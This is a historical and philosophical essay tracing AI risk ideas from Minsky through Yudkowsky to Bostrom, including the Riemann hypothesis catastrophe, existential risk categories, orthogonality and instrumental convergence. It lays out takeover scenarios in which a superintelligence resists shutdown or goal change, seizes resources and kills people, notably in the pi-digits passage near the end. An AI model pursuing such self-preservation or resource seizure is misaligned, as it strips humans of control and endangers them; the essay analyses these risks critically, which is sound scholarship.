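Minsky called self-improving programs the "ultimate risk", and thought that laziness would tempt people to build them as much as ambition would. He joked that anyone offered three wishes by a genie would first ask it what they wanted most. The joke connects self-deception with loss of control, because people who let a machine work out their wishes have nothing left to check its answers against.

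Minsky took his examples from fiction. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* run people's lives to keep them from harming themselves. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, a machine decides to save humanity from an unsuspected enemy, whatever the cost. Arthur C. Clarke's HAL concludes that its human crew cannot properly appreciate their mission. Only the Mailman, the villain of *True Names*, has ambitions of its own. The machines in the other three stories believe they are serving people or their mission, and they can do great harm without hating anyone.

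Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 about machines that grant wishes literally. He advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Minsky's point about self-deception makes that advice harder to follow, because people may have no exact purpose to put in. A history of the subject on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI risk writers, links Minsky's worry to Yudkowsky's later proposal that a machine should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

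Minsky had already warned of all three risks in an early version of the afterword, which Minsky (1984) labelled the "Society of Mind" version after his theory of how minds work. He later revised the text considerably for the web, but kept the three risks and added a sentence to the passage on self-deception: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous."

### Did he say that machines might keep us as pets?

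One of Minsky's best-known warnings is also the least reliable. It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article published that November about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, reach genius level a few months later, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Darrach also reported Minsky's fear that computers designing better computers could get out of control. Minsky said that switching off a system that defended a country or ran its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians would then have America at their mercy. He added that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

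The same article portrays Minsky as welcoming the change. When Darrach asked whether evolution in circuits had now replaced evolution in living tissue, Minsky said "And why not?" and added that the human brain is only a computer that happens to be made of meat. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, went further. He hoped that people and machines could work together without conflict, but if he had to choose a side, he would be loyal to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise". These successionist views appeared in a mass-market magazine 18 years before *Mind Children*.

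It is unclear how much of this Minsky really said. Muehlhauser (2016) gathered the evidence in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and denied quotations that the article attributed to him. Daniel Crevier, another historian, wrote that Minsky vehemently denied making the forecast of three to eight years, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky said that this quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists behind the robot Shakey, told McCorduck that the laboratory was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Yet Darrach opened his article by describing in detail how he watched the robot push a block off a platform. He also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the machine could explore the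 Moon for months without instructions, but according to Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor.

The denials that name a particular quotation all concern the forecast, not the remark about pets, although the rebuttal McCorduck described may have covered that too. After so many mistakes, we can't rely on the remark as Minsky's own words. The worry fits what he wrote under his own name in 1984, and he had said in 1961 that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". But the Life article is poor evidence that he was already afraid of losing control in 1970.

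### The Riemann hypothesis and the Foresight meeting

Another warning linked with Minsky needs neither a villain nor a misunderstood order. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, which mathematicians have not proved. The example runs as follows:

1. People ask a very powerful AI to prove the hypothesis.
2. The problem is extremely hard, and more computing power improves the AI's chances of solving it.
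3. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", meaning matter arranged so that it computes as efficiently as possible. The Earth and everyone on it become part of the computer.

Wiener's bottle factory went wrong because the owner asked for the wrong thing, as many bottles as possible. Here the request is harmless, and people die because of the means the machine chooses. This is the danger Minsky had put first in 1984, though on a much larger scale. The same danger would arise with many other requests, since more computing power helps with almost anything, and Bostrom later made this the basis of a general argument, instrumental convergence. Even if the machine would stop once it had its proof, it would have to decide how much matter to use before it knew how much it needed, and if no proof exists, it might never stop.

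The best evidence that Minsky used the example comes from a mailing-list post, *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2001), in which Yudkowsky said that Minsky had raised it in a talk the previous autumn. Yudkowsky had named it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" and credited it to Minsky in a paper that was about to appear. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky, who phrased it slightly differently.

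Minsky already took the dangers of AI seriously a decade before the talk. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology and whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalled in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) that the two of them talked about AI safety around 1990 and that Minsky told him to write the ideas up. Drexler's recollection does not establish when Minsky came up with the Riemann example.

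Minsky gave that talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He had already listed "Advisor, Foresight Institute" among his titles in *Virtual Molecular Reality* (Minsky, 1995). He spoke immediately after Yudkowsky, then 21, whose talk had touched on "Friendly AI", his name for AI with goals that are good for people. The only first-hand account of what followed is Yudkowsky's, and he wrote it to defend himself.

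During the discussion Yudkowsky tried to answer the Riemann example. He argued that under most definitions of Friendliness the scenario would be a case of a subgoal "stomping on a supergoal". An AI built to benefit people would treat the proof as one way of benefiting them. Killing everyone to get it would defeat that purpose, so the AI would not do it. Minsky interrupted to say he didn't believe anyone could give a real definition of Friendliness. Yudkowsky said he would come to that, but wanted to deal with the scenario as stated first. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Minsky then said, "Get this person away from the microphone." Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute appeared beside Yudkowsky and asked him to come away.

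Yudkowsky wrote that he had not been impolite and that the incident had hurt him deeply. He had meant to forget it, and described it publicly in February 2001 only because rumours had turned it into a shouting match between the two men and were affecting people who might have invited him to speak.

If Yudkowsky remembered the exchange correctly, Minsky was rude, but his objection had some merit. Yudkowsky's reply works only if engineers can give an AI the overall goal of benefiting people, and Minsky had argued in 1984 that people do not know clearly what they want. Still, engineers could rule out the Riemann case without a complete definition of what people want. Any goal that puts human survival above proving a theorem would be enough, if they could reliably build it in. A definition matters more in cases like *With Folded Hands*, where the machine tries to help people but has the wrong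 idea of what helps them.

### Machines we become and machines we command

Minsky's welcome and his warnings mostly concern different machines. In 1984 he wrote about servants, programs that people command and that can misread an order or acquire goals of their own. In 1994 he wrote mainly about people who replace their own parts until they are machines themselves, which leaves no orders to misread. He could therefore fear the servants and still look forward to people becoming machines without contradicting himself.

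This explains a good deal, but not all of it. The new minds he imagined in 1994 would need designers, and a careless designer could make the mistake he had described in 1984. The machine scientists he praised to Horgan were not rebuilt humans either. He also doubted whether people could become machines. In the afterword he asked whether a copy of a person inside a machine would be an extension of that person or only a new "person-thing" that resembled them. He told Horgan he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma felt while playing, but to feel it he would need all of Ma's memories, and then he would be Ma and no longer Minsky. By the same reasoning, someone who kept adding to their mind might eventually stop being the same person.

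Calling the machines children makes Minsky's welcome easier to reconcile with his warning, because parents expect their children to have goals of their own. Putting those goals first would be a failure in a servant, but in a grown child it may only be part of growing up. The event Minsky feared in 1984 might therefore be acceptable if the machines were our heirs. But an AI that turned the Earth into a computer to prove a theorem would also be our creation, and that outcome looks much like the "meaningless waste" he wanted to avoid. The 1994 essay implies that some successors would be worth having and others would not, but it offers no way to tell them apart.

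Minsky later said that such disaster scenarios were hard to take seriously, because he expected AI systems to go through a lot of testing before anyone used them. Testing would probably catch many careless mistakes, but it is much less useful against the risk he had called the ultimate one, because a program that keeps improving itself can become quite different after passing the tests.

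## How did Eliezer Yudkowsky go from welcoming superintelligence to fearing it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to fear superintelligence mainly because he stopped assuming that it would be good. As a teenager in the 1990s, he believed that a mind far smarter than ours would discover what is right and do it, so he wanted people to build one as fast as possible, even if it killed them. Between 2000 and 2002, he came to believe that a brilliant machine could pursue a worthless goal. He continued to expect superintelligence, and he still wants people to build it one day.

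### The slogan of 1996

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that history would reach a point where "the world will pass beyond our understanding." He thought Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky published the online essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. In his announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he wrote that nobody could comprehend beings smarter than humans, so discussing life after the Singularity was futile. He also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of his harshest critics, reports in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that Yudkowsky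 then expected the Singularity in 2021 and soon moved the date to 2025.

Yudkowsky called this meaning of life "interim" because he did not know the real one and wanted a machine to find it. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a post from December 1996, he argued that any being that questions all its goals will ask what the meaning of life is. He concluded that a "Power", his word for a superintelligent being, would be ethical as long as this reasoning could override the goals its programmers had built in. He warned against giving machines anything like Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which could backfire badly. Moravec's plan for robot companies relied on laws of this kind.

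By September 1998 Yudkowsky had decided that "large chunks" of his essay were wrong. He had assumed that if the Powers were ethical, he would survive and become one himself. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but he now accepted that they might take people apart for "spare atoms" because that was efficient. He still thought people should build them. He wrote that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly be dead in a billion years. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked. He added that his dedication to the Singularity would be almost the same whether the probabilities of these dark outcomes were 0% or 90%.

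Yudkowsky's welcome was harsher than Moravec's. Moravec promised people a pension and suggested that the machines might one day recreate the dead. Yudkowsky promised nothing, because he welcomed the machines in the belief that whatever they did would be right, rather than as our descendants.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky set out his early reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several blog posts from 2008 about his own mistakes. It runs roughly as follows:

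1. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth exactly zero.
2. In that case it makes no difference what anyone does, so people can ignore it when they decide what to do.
3. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on it, so the problem is probably too hard for them. A superintelligence could solve it and would act on the answer.
4. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

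Step 2 uses expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the chance that life has a meaning, the expected value of building the machine exceeds that of not building it by *p* × (value of a world with the machine − value of a world without it). If life has no meaning, everything is worth zero, so that case adds nothing. As long as the machine does good, building it has the higher expected value however small *p* is.

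The argument also gave him a quick reply to anyone who objected that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. He could say that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the objector had no grounds for complaint.

We should be cautious about the 2008 version, because Yudkowsky wrote that he did not trust his memory and asked readers not to make him reread his old work, which was "too much pain". But the old work that survives mostly supports him. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998) he called it moderately probable that life is meaningless, and set the possibility aside because it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". Both texts also name the experience of pleasure as one of the things most likely to have value in itself. The 2008 post makes the argument look more settled than it was. He dates it to 1997, but part of it was already in the post of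 December 1996, and by 1998 he had dropped the assumption that an ethical machine would spare us.

The 1998 text also gives a fuller reason for step 3. "Questions of morality are questions of truth," Yudkowsky wrote, and he argued that truths last better than lies as a mind becomes more intelligent. He imagined an AI that had some goals it could justify and some that were arbitrary, and that examined them all each time it redesigned itself. An arbitrary goal that failed even once would not come back, because nothing supported it. He made fun of people who expected to still enjoy chocolate after the Singularity. He gave an 85% chance that there was a level of intelligence at which the justified goals were certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design.

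Yudkowsky did not claim to know what the justified goals would be. He thought humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences still needed atoms, whether they valued humans, and whether they would upgrade them by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead." He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said his opinion of the arguments changed from month to month.

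Yudkowsky had another argument for speed, one that held even if the machines were not certain to do right. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999) he replied to den Otter, a member of the mailing list, who thought that a rational person should delay the Singularity until he could become a Power, or superintelligence, himself. Den Otter wrote that any other Power would have us at its mercy, a case of "God vs monkeys with fancy toys." Yudkowsky answered that delay made a war with nanotechnology more likely. Self-copying "goo" could not choose to spare people, but a Power might be kind. He concluded that people should build an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

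This argument works only if waiting is almost certain to be fatal. A one-in-ten chance of a benevolent machine is better than certain death, but worse than an even chance of surviving without the machine. According to Torres, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. That did not happen, so waiting has been much safer than he assumed.

### Why the argument fails

Step 3 assumes that a mind that knows what is good will do it. But a superintelligence could work out which outcomes have the most value and act to bring them about, and a copy of it with one small added step that reverses its goal would act to bring about the outcomes with the least value. The copy would be just as intelligent and would know everything the original knows, including what is good.

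In 1998, Yudkowsky might have replied that the copy would notice that its goal was arbitrary and drop it. But the copy would need some standard for deciding whether to drop it, and its only standard is the goal itself. Dropping the goal would lead to more value in the world, which the copy is trying to prevent. A mind that gives up goals it can't justify must already want its goals to be justified, and the argument doesn't show that every intelligent mind would want that.

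Steps 1 and 2 leave out the possibility that no value exists apart from the creatures who care about things. Even then, people would still care whether they and their children live. If this possibility has probability *q*, it adds *q* × (what people would think of a world with the machine − what they would think of a world without it) to the expected value of building the machine. If the machine kills everyone, this term is hugely negative and does not cancel. Yudkowsky could ignore extinction only because he had given this case a value of zero.

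In 2008 he offered a similar diagnosis of his earlier thinking. He had thought of value as a kind of substance that the universe either contains or lacks, so that "life is meaningless" meant a quantity of zero. But giving every outcome a value of 100 would affect a decision no differently from giving every outcome zero, because only the differences between outcomes matter. He had also thought of "should" as a force that moves any mind that understands it, and had unknowingly assumed that this was what people mean by "right".

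Yudkowsky later thought he had made the same mistake about morality and consciousness, treating his own confusion as a fact about the world. At the time, he wrote, he believed that no computation could produce consciousness and that the brain must rely on undiscovered physics. Penrose drew a similar conclusion about the brain and inferred that computers would never understand anything, whereas Yudkowsky inferred that humans needed a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

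### An institute to build the machine

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005, because he thought failure would mean the end of intelligent life in the solar system. His *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999, updated 2000) described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors."

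The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000. Its founders wanted it to build a superintelligence, and Torres quotes Yudkowsky as expecting his team to succeed "probably around 2008 or 2010". *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he wrote in 2000 and revised in 2001, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create it. Years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

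The change had already started when the institute opened. In the autumn of 2000, before Minsky interrupted him at the Foresight meeting, Yudkowsky was talking about "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he asked whether a mind at least as intelligent as a human would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". He treated the answer as something designers decide when they build its goal system. Three years earlier he had called it "totally improbable" that a superintelligence could keep goals humans programmed into it, and had warned that nobody should try. Drexler was among those who endorsed the new work.

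Still, he kept working towards building the machine. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of his 2008 posts, he wrote that in 2001 he took friendliness into account but did not emotionally believe he could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who knows what car accidents are and still doesn't wear a seat belt. He had the right question nearly two years before it alarmed him, so its presence in his work of 2000 and 2001 does not mean he had already changed sides.

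### Late 2002

Yudkowsky dates this change to late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and realised what they would have done. He had long accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone before the Singularity, but he had believed that the Singularity itself, if people reached it, would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Once he saw that it could go wrong, he decided he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code.

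Yudkowsky did consider disaster in the 1990s. In 1998 he wrote calmly about a painful death for the whole human race, but he imagined those deaths as a sacrifice for something greater, or as an event in a universe where nothing mattered anyway. In 1999 he admitted that a Power might be hostile, and argued that the risk was worth taking. In the 2008 post, he wrote that he had claimed to allow for a fundamental mistake and had argued for tolerating the risk, but that the risk had never been real to him.

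After 2002 he adopted a new rule of not going ahead until he knew it was safe. He wrote that nature could kill him even if his project was the best one available and he had excellent arguments for taking the risk. That is true, but it does not answer his 1999 argument, because a dangerous machine would still be the better bet if waiting really meant certain death. The rule makes sense only if a carelessly built superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone and waiting is not. He supported the first condition by pointing to "the smallness of the target in the search space", meaning that very few of the goals a machine could have would be safe for us, but he did not show that waiting was less dangerous.

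Readers raised this immediately. One, whom another commenter addressed as Shane Legg, the name of a later co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on doing the safety work first would probably lose the race. He also doubted that people could solve the problem without a concrete design to work on. The other commenter replied that there was no point in finishing sooner unless you knew that your plan would lead to a good outcome. This is a fair answer to a developer tempted to hurry, but a less careful rival could still finish first, as Vinge had argued in 1993.

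On 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, if anyone would spend at least a hundred million dollars a year on it. Nobody was offering the money, and computers kept getting faster, so he stayed with AI. He chose to work on theory before code, but he still aimed to build a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's next attempt to say what the machine should aim at was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that it pursue what people would want if they were better informed. In 1996 he had also wanted a machine to answer the moral question for us, but he now expected it to find the answer in human beings, so a machine that killed everyone could no longer turn out to be right.

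### What he kept

Yudkowsky kept his forecast. In *Singularity Analysis* he had described more carefully than Good how an intelligence explosion might work. A program uses its intelligence to make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent. If each round brings a smaller gain, the program stalls. At a level he called the "Transcend Point", the gains become large enough to keep the process going. This identifies the condition missing from Good's argument, but does not show that any machine would meet it. Yudkowsky expected AI to get stuck for a time below human level and then shoot past it, though he admitted that his view of where the last obstacle lay was "just a guess". Max More, a philosopher and transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits), doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky conceded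 that More could be right.

Yudkowsky warns on his personal website that most of his old writing is obsolete. He tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and is unsure about 2002 and 2003. But he also says that technology will soon, on a historical scale, produce minds smarter than any human. He no longer calls this the "Singularity" because people have given that word so many other meanings.

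He also kept his hope for humanity's future. In *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999), he wanted to serve "the ultimate good" and hoped it would turn out to mean endless growth for every human being. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (January 2002), he asked whether people who lived forever would have to alter their own minds to avoid boredom, for example so that they could enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years. Vinge had worried about the same thing, but Yudkowsky thought people could find activities that would stay fun. In the 1990s he was willing to give up endless human growth if the ultimate good required it, but he later made it part of a good superintelligence's purpose.

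In 1998, Yudkowsky pictured efficient machines using people as raw material, and he assumed that they would have a good reason. By 2016 he saw the same event as a danger. That year he gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of premises and asked which ones Caplan denied. One of them, as Caplan (2016) reproduces it, is that a machine built to make paperclips need not hate you to kill you, because "you're made out of atoms that it can use to make paperclips".

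Another premise on the list is "AIs are not automatically nice; moral internalism is false." Moral internalism is the view that anyone who recognises that an act is right has some motive to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and assumed that the second clause meant roughly the same thing. But the second clause also implies that a machine could understand morality and not care about it. Yudkowsky can therefore still say that killing everyone is wrong, which would be hard if he had merely gone from believing in a cosmic morality to believing in none.

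### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

For years Yudkowsky looked for a safe way to build superintelligence and doubted that anyone could hold the technology back for long. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a Scientific American interview, he told Horgan that he would ideally move the research to an island and publish nothing, but did not expect any law to delay AI for long.

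By 2025, Yudkowsky was asking the world to stop trying to build superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if anyone, anywhere, built one with current methods and knowledge, it would kill everyone on Earth. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that humanity "should build artificial superintelligence someday" but should back off for the foreseeable future.

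In the supplement, Yudkowsky answers the question he asked in 1998. He and Soares say that they care about minds of any kind, including ones that run on transistors and have values unlike ours. They object that the machines people are now on course to build would not be "something greater". Such a machine might not be conscious. Even if it were, it would probably not want a universe full of other flourishing minds, and it could use its head start to prevent anyone else from creating one. They argue that tolerating strange new forms of life requires not giving all power to a mind that would not tolerate others.

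Soares illustrates this with a 2023 parable. An engineer who values complexity isn't worried about AI, because he expects its goals to be complex. The AI burns every human for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. No two shows are alike, so the result is complex, but there is no audience and the AI feels nothing. The parable is a good answer to anyone who thinks complexity is enough to make a future worth having. It isn't evidence that a real AI would be like this one, because Soares simply assumes that the AI feels nothing and wants puppet shows.

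Torres accuses both men of hiding how little they mind being replaced. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not concerned about replacement by a better organism, only "that the organism won't be better." He told Daniel Faggella, who openly argues that humanity should give way to greater minds, that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, but added that we don't face that choice. Torres infers from this that human extinction does not matter to him as long as the right successors exist.

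The quotations show that Yudkowsky's objection to succession depends on who the successors are. Torres is right that a reader of the book alone could easily miss this, since Yudkowsky and Soares left the subject for the supplement. But accepting a terrible loss when there is no other way doesn't make someone indifferent to it. The supplement calls the killing of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and Yudkowsky has said that he sees the case for letting living people keep their own brains. In 1998 he believed that a superintelligence that used us for atoms would be doing so for the best, but he no longer believes this.

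Torres also doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a guarantee of safety for every new version of a self-rewriting program to a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can solve the problem in principle. In 1998 Yudkowsky would have agreed with Yampolskiy that built-in goals do not survive repeated redesign, though he thought that something better would replace them. His present position depends on goals being much more durable. If bad goals would survive every redesign, as he fears, good ones could too, but engineers would have to get them right before the redesigning began.

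## How did Nick Bostrom turn the same forecast into an argument about catastrophe?

Nick Bostrom began with Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and shared his expectation that machines would overtake humans. Over the next sixteen years he worked out two ways this could end in catastrophe. A single machine with a badly chosen goal could take over, or competition among many machines could slowly remove everything that makes a future worth having. But he did not define catastrophe as the end of the human species, so he left room for machine successors he would welcome.

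### Two estimates of the brain

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) set out the case that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. Much of the argument was about hardware, and Bostrom compared two estimates of how fast a computer must run to match a human brain.

The lower estimate was Moravec's, scaled up from the retina to 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same as his 100 million MIPS. Bostrom calculated the higher one from the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons, with about 5,000 synapses each. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, worth perhaps 5 bits apiece. Multiplying these gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought this was close to an upper limit, because the brain often needs large groups of neurons to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

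The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom estimated when its successors would match the computing power of the human brain.

| Estimate | Operations per second | If speed doubles every 12 months | If speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2008 |
| Bostrom's, from counting synapses | 10¹⁷ | 2015 | 2024 |

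IBM's Blue Gene/L computer passed Moravec's figure in 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. He had allowed for this, because he thought the software would need discoveries in neuroscience, and he made "a wild guess" that those would take fifteen years. He expected neural networks to learn from experience much as a child does, but he thought backpropagation, the usual way of training them, worked badly on large networks. Developers have since used it to train the largest AI models in the world. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to make the case for an early date, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

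Bostrom wrote about all this with little alarm. He said that superintelligence might threaten human survival, and that people disagreed about whether programmers could guarantee its obedience. He thought development might continue even without a guarantee, partly because people might not see "the gradual displacement of biological humans with machines as necessarily a bad outcome". He did not say whether he held that view himself.

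### What counts as a catastrophe

Four years later he had a word for the worst outcomes. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as a threat that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided these disasters into four kinds:

- In a bang, a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life. One of his examples is a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, as in Minsky's Riemann example.
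- In a crunch, humans live on but never reach "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. A world government that stopped all progress could cause one.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives in a very narrow form. One upload might make itself superintelligent, prevent anyone else from uploading and arrange the world to suit itself.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value.

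The definition concerns the survival and potential of intelligent life that began on Earth, which need not be human. If humans died out and left digital heirs who lived rich lives, intelligent life would have survived and its potential might be intact. The Future of Humanity Institute accepted this in an FAQ quoted in LessWrong's *Existential Risk*. It said that humans replacing themselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be one if the successors had much poorer lives.

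The crunch category goes further, implying that humanity would suffer an existential disaster if it stayed human forever, however comfortably. This view fits Bostrom's transhumanism (he wrote that current humanity need not be the endpoint of evolution), and Moravec could have agreed with nearly all of it.

However, the definition does not settle which successors are good enough. Bostrom described posthumans as beings "that we might one day be able to become", and we cannot become machines that someone else built from scratch. He also admitted that we can't tell which outcomes are shrieks unless we know what is desirable, and he did not try to settle that question.

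Torres complained in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that the 2002 paper also describes an existential risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled". Moravec's forecast is a catastrophe by definition if the concern is humankind, but if the concern is intelligent life, whether it is a catastrophe depends on what the machines are like. Bostrom later wrote, in *Existential Risk*, of "premature extinction" and the loss of "desirable future development", which still leaves people to decide what is desirable.

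In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves considers a definition based on intelligent and sentient life, and allows that humans might have "relevantly similar successors". Adding sentience closes a gap, because the first half of Bostrom's definition, read literally, could count unconscious machines as intelligent life. Their takeover would then be a catastrophe only under the second half, as a loss of potential.

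Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. He proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", of maximising the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without such a disaster. Yet he did not want to delay superintelligence. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help them with other dangers, especially self-copying nanotechnology.

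### How competition could empty the future

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom examined the whimper that worried him most. He had already outlined the argument in an appendix to the 2002 paper:

1. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves before a rival overtook them. Their evolution could therefore be far faster than ours.
2. Some of them would spend part of their resources on activities that bring no economic return, which he called hobbies. They would compete badly against others that put everything into work.
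3. If nobody enforced their property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists would die out. Even if somebody did, they would own a shrinking share of the colonised universe.
4. The activities that survived would be the most productive ones. Nothing guarantees that we would value them, or that they would involve any consciousness.

Although evolution on Earth produced play and conscious minds, Bostrom argued that play presumably evolved because it was useful to animals and might stop being useful. He also gave little weight to life's apparent progress from simple creatures to complex ones, because any beings able to ask about their past will find that it led to beings like themselves, even if evolution usually doesn't produce such beings.

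The 2004 paper described one way consciousness could disappear. Uploads might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that did the work better, until nothing remained that we would recognise as a person. Bostrom returned to this in *Superintelligence* and imagined the extreme case, a society he compared to Disneyland with no children. It could have economic and technical marvels, and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no conscious being to benefit from them.

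I. J. Good had imagined something similar in his zombie world, but he was supposing that machines cannot be conscious. Bostrom allowed that they could be, and feared that competition would favor those that gave up consciousness to save resources. In his story, this could happen through each upload making a sensible business decision, even if nobody hated humans or misunderstood an order.

Moravec had expected much the same contest among his Exes in space. He could accept it because he valued the growth of information, which the contest might well speed up. Bostrom valued particular activities and experiences, which can vanish while information keeps growing.

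Both men proposed taxes, though Moravec's would not reach the companies' space divisions. Bostrom suggested taxing those without hobbies to support those with them, but saw that this would fail if some societies refused, because their untaxed members would outcompete everyone else. He concluded that the only solution might be a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. A singleton brings its own danger, since a stable world government with the wrong values is one of his shrieks. He did not estimate which danger was greater.

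The fourth step is the least secure, because nobody knows whether a mind can plan and do science as well as possible without being conscious. If it can't, the society would still have conscious members, though they might work without rest or joy. Bostrom claimed only that consciousness might disappear, which is enough to argue that there is a risk but not to predict that it will happen.

### Almost any goal, and the same means

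In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned to the danger from a single machine and argued for two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be, so a brilliant machine could in principle pursue a trivial or a cruel one. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He allowed a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

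Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means help with almost any goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals will probably seek them. Bostrom listed five:

- staying in existence
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

He credited the underlying idea to two papers from 2008 by Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist.

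One of Bostrom's examples, a machine that calculates the digits of pi, shows how the theses work together:

1. Engineers build a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. By the orthogonality thesis, it can be brilliant and still place no value on human lives.
2. It will calculate fewer digits if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent both.
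3. Faster computers calculate more digits. It therefore has a reason to improve itself and gather matter and energy without limit.
4. People might interfere, and their bodies and their planet contain matter that it could use. While it needs them, cooperation may bring the most digits. Once it expects more digits without them, it has a reason to kill them.

A more modest goal may not help. Bostrom considered a machine told to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on gathering resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as the checking didn't use up anything it valued. But he attached conditions to the third step. The machine needs technology that makes new resources easy to acquire, and it must not face rivals of similar power. He admitted that nobody fully understood what a superintelligence would do if it suspected that others like it existed.

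The two theses show that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, which is enough to refute Butler's assumption that superior machines would have superior characters. To argue that one is likely, Bostrom also claimed that it would probably be technically easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with human values. He gave little support for this in 2012. The claim could become false if engineers learn to build human-like values into machines, and AI risk writers have since devoted much of their effort to making that happen.

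### Moral insight and unstable goals

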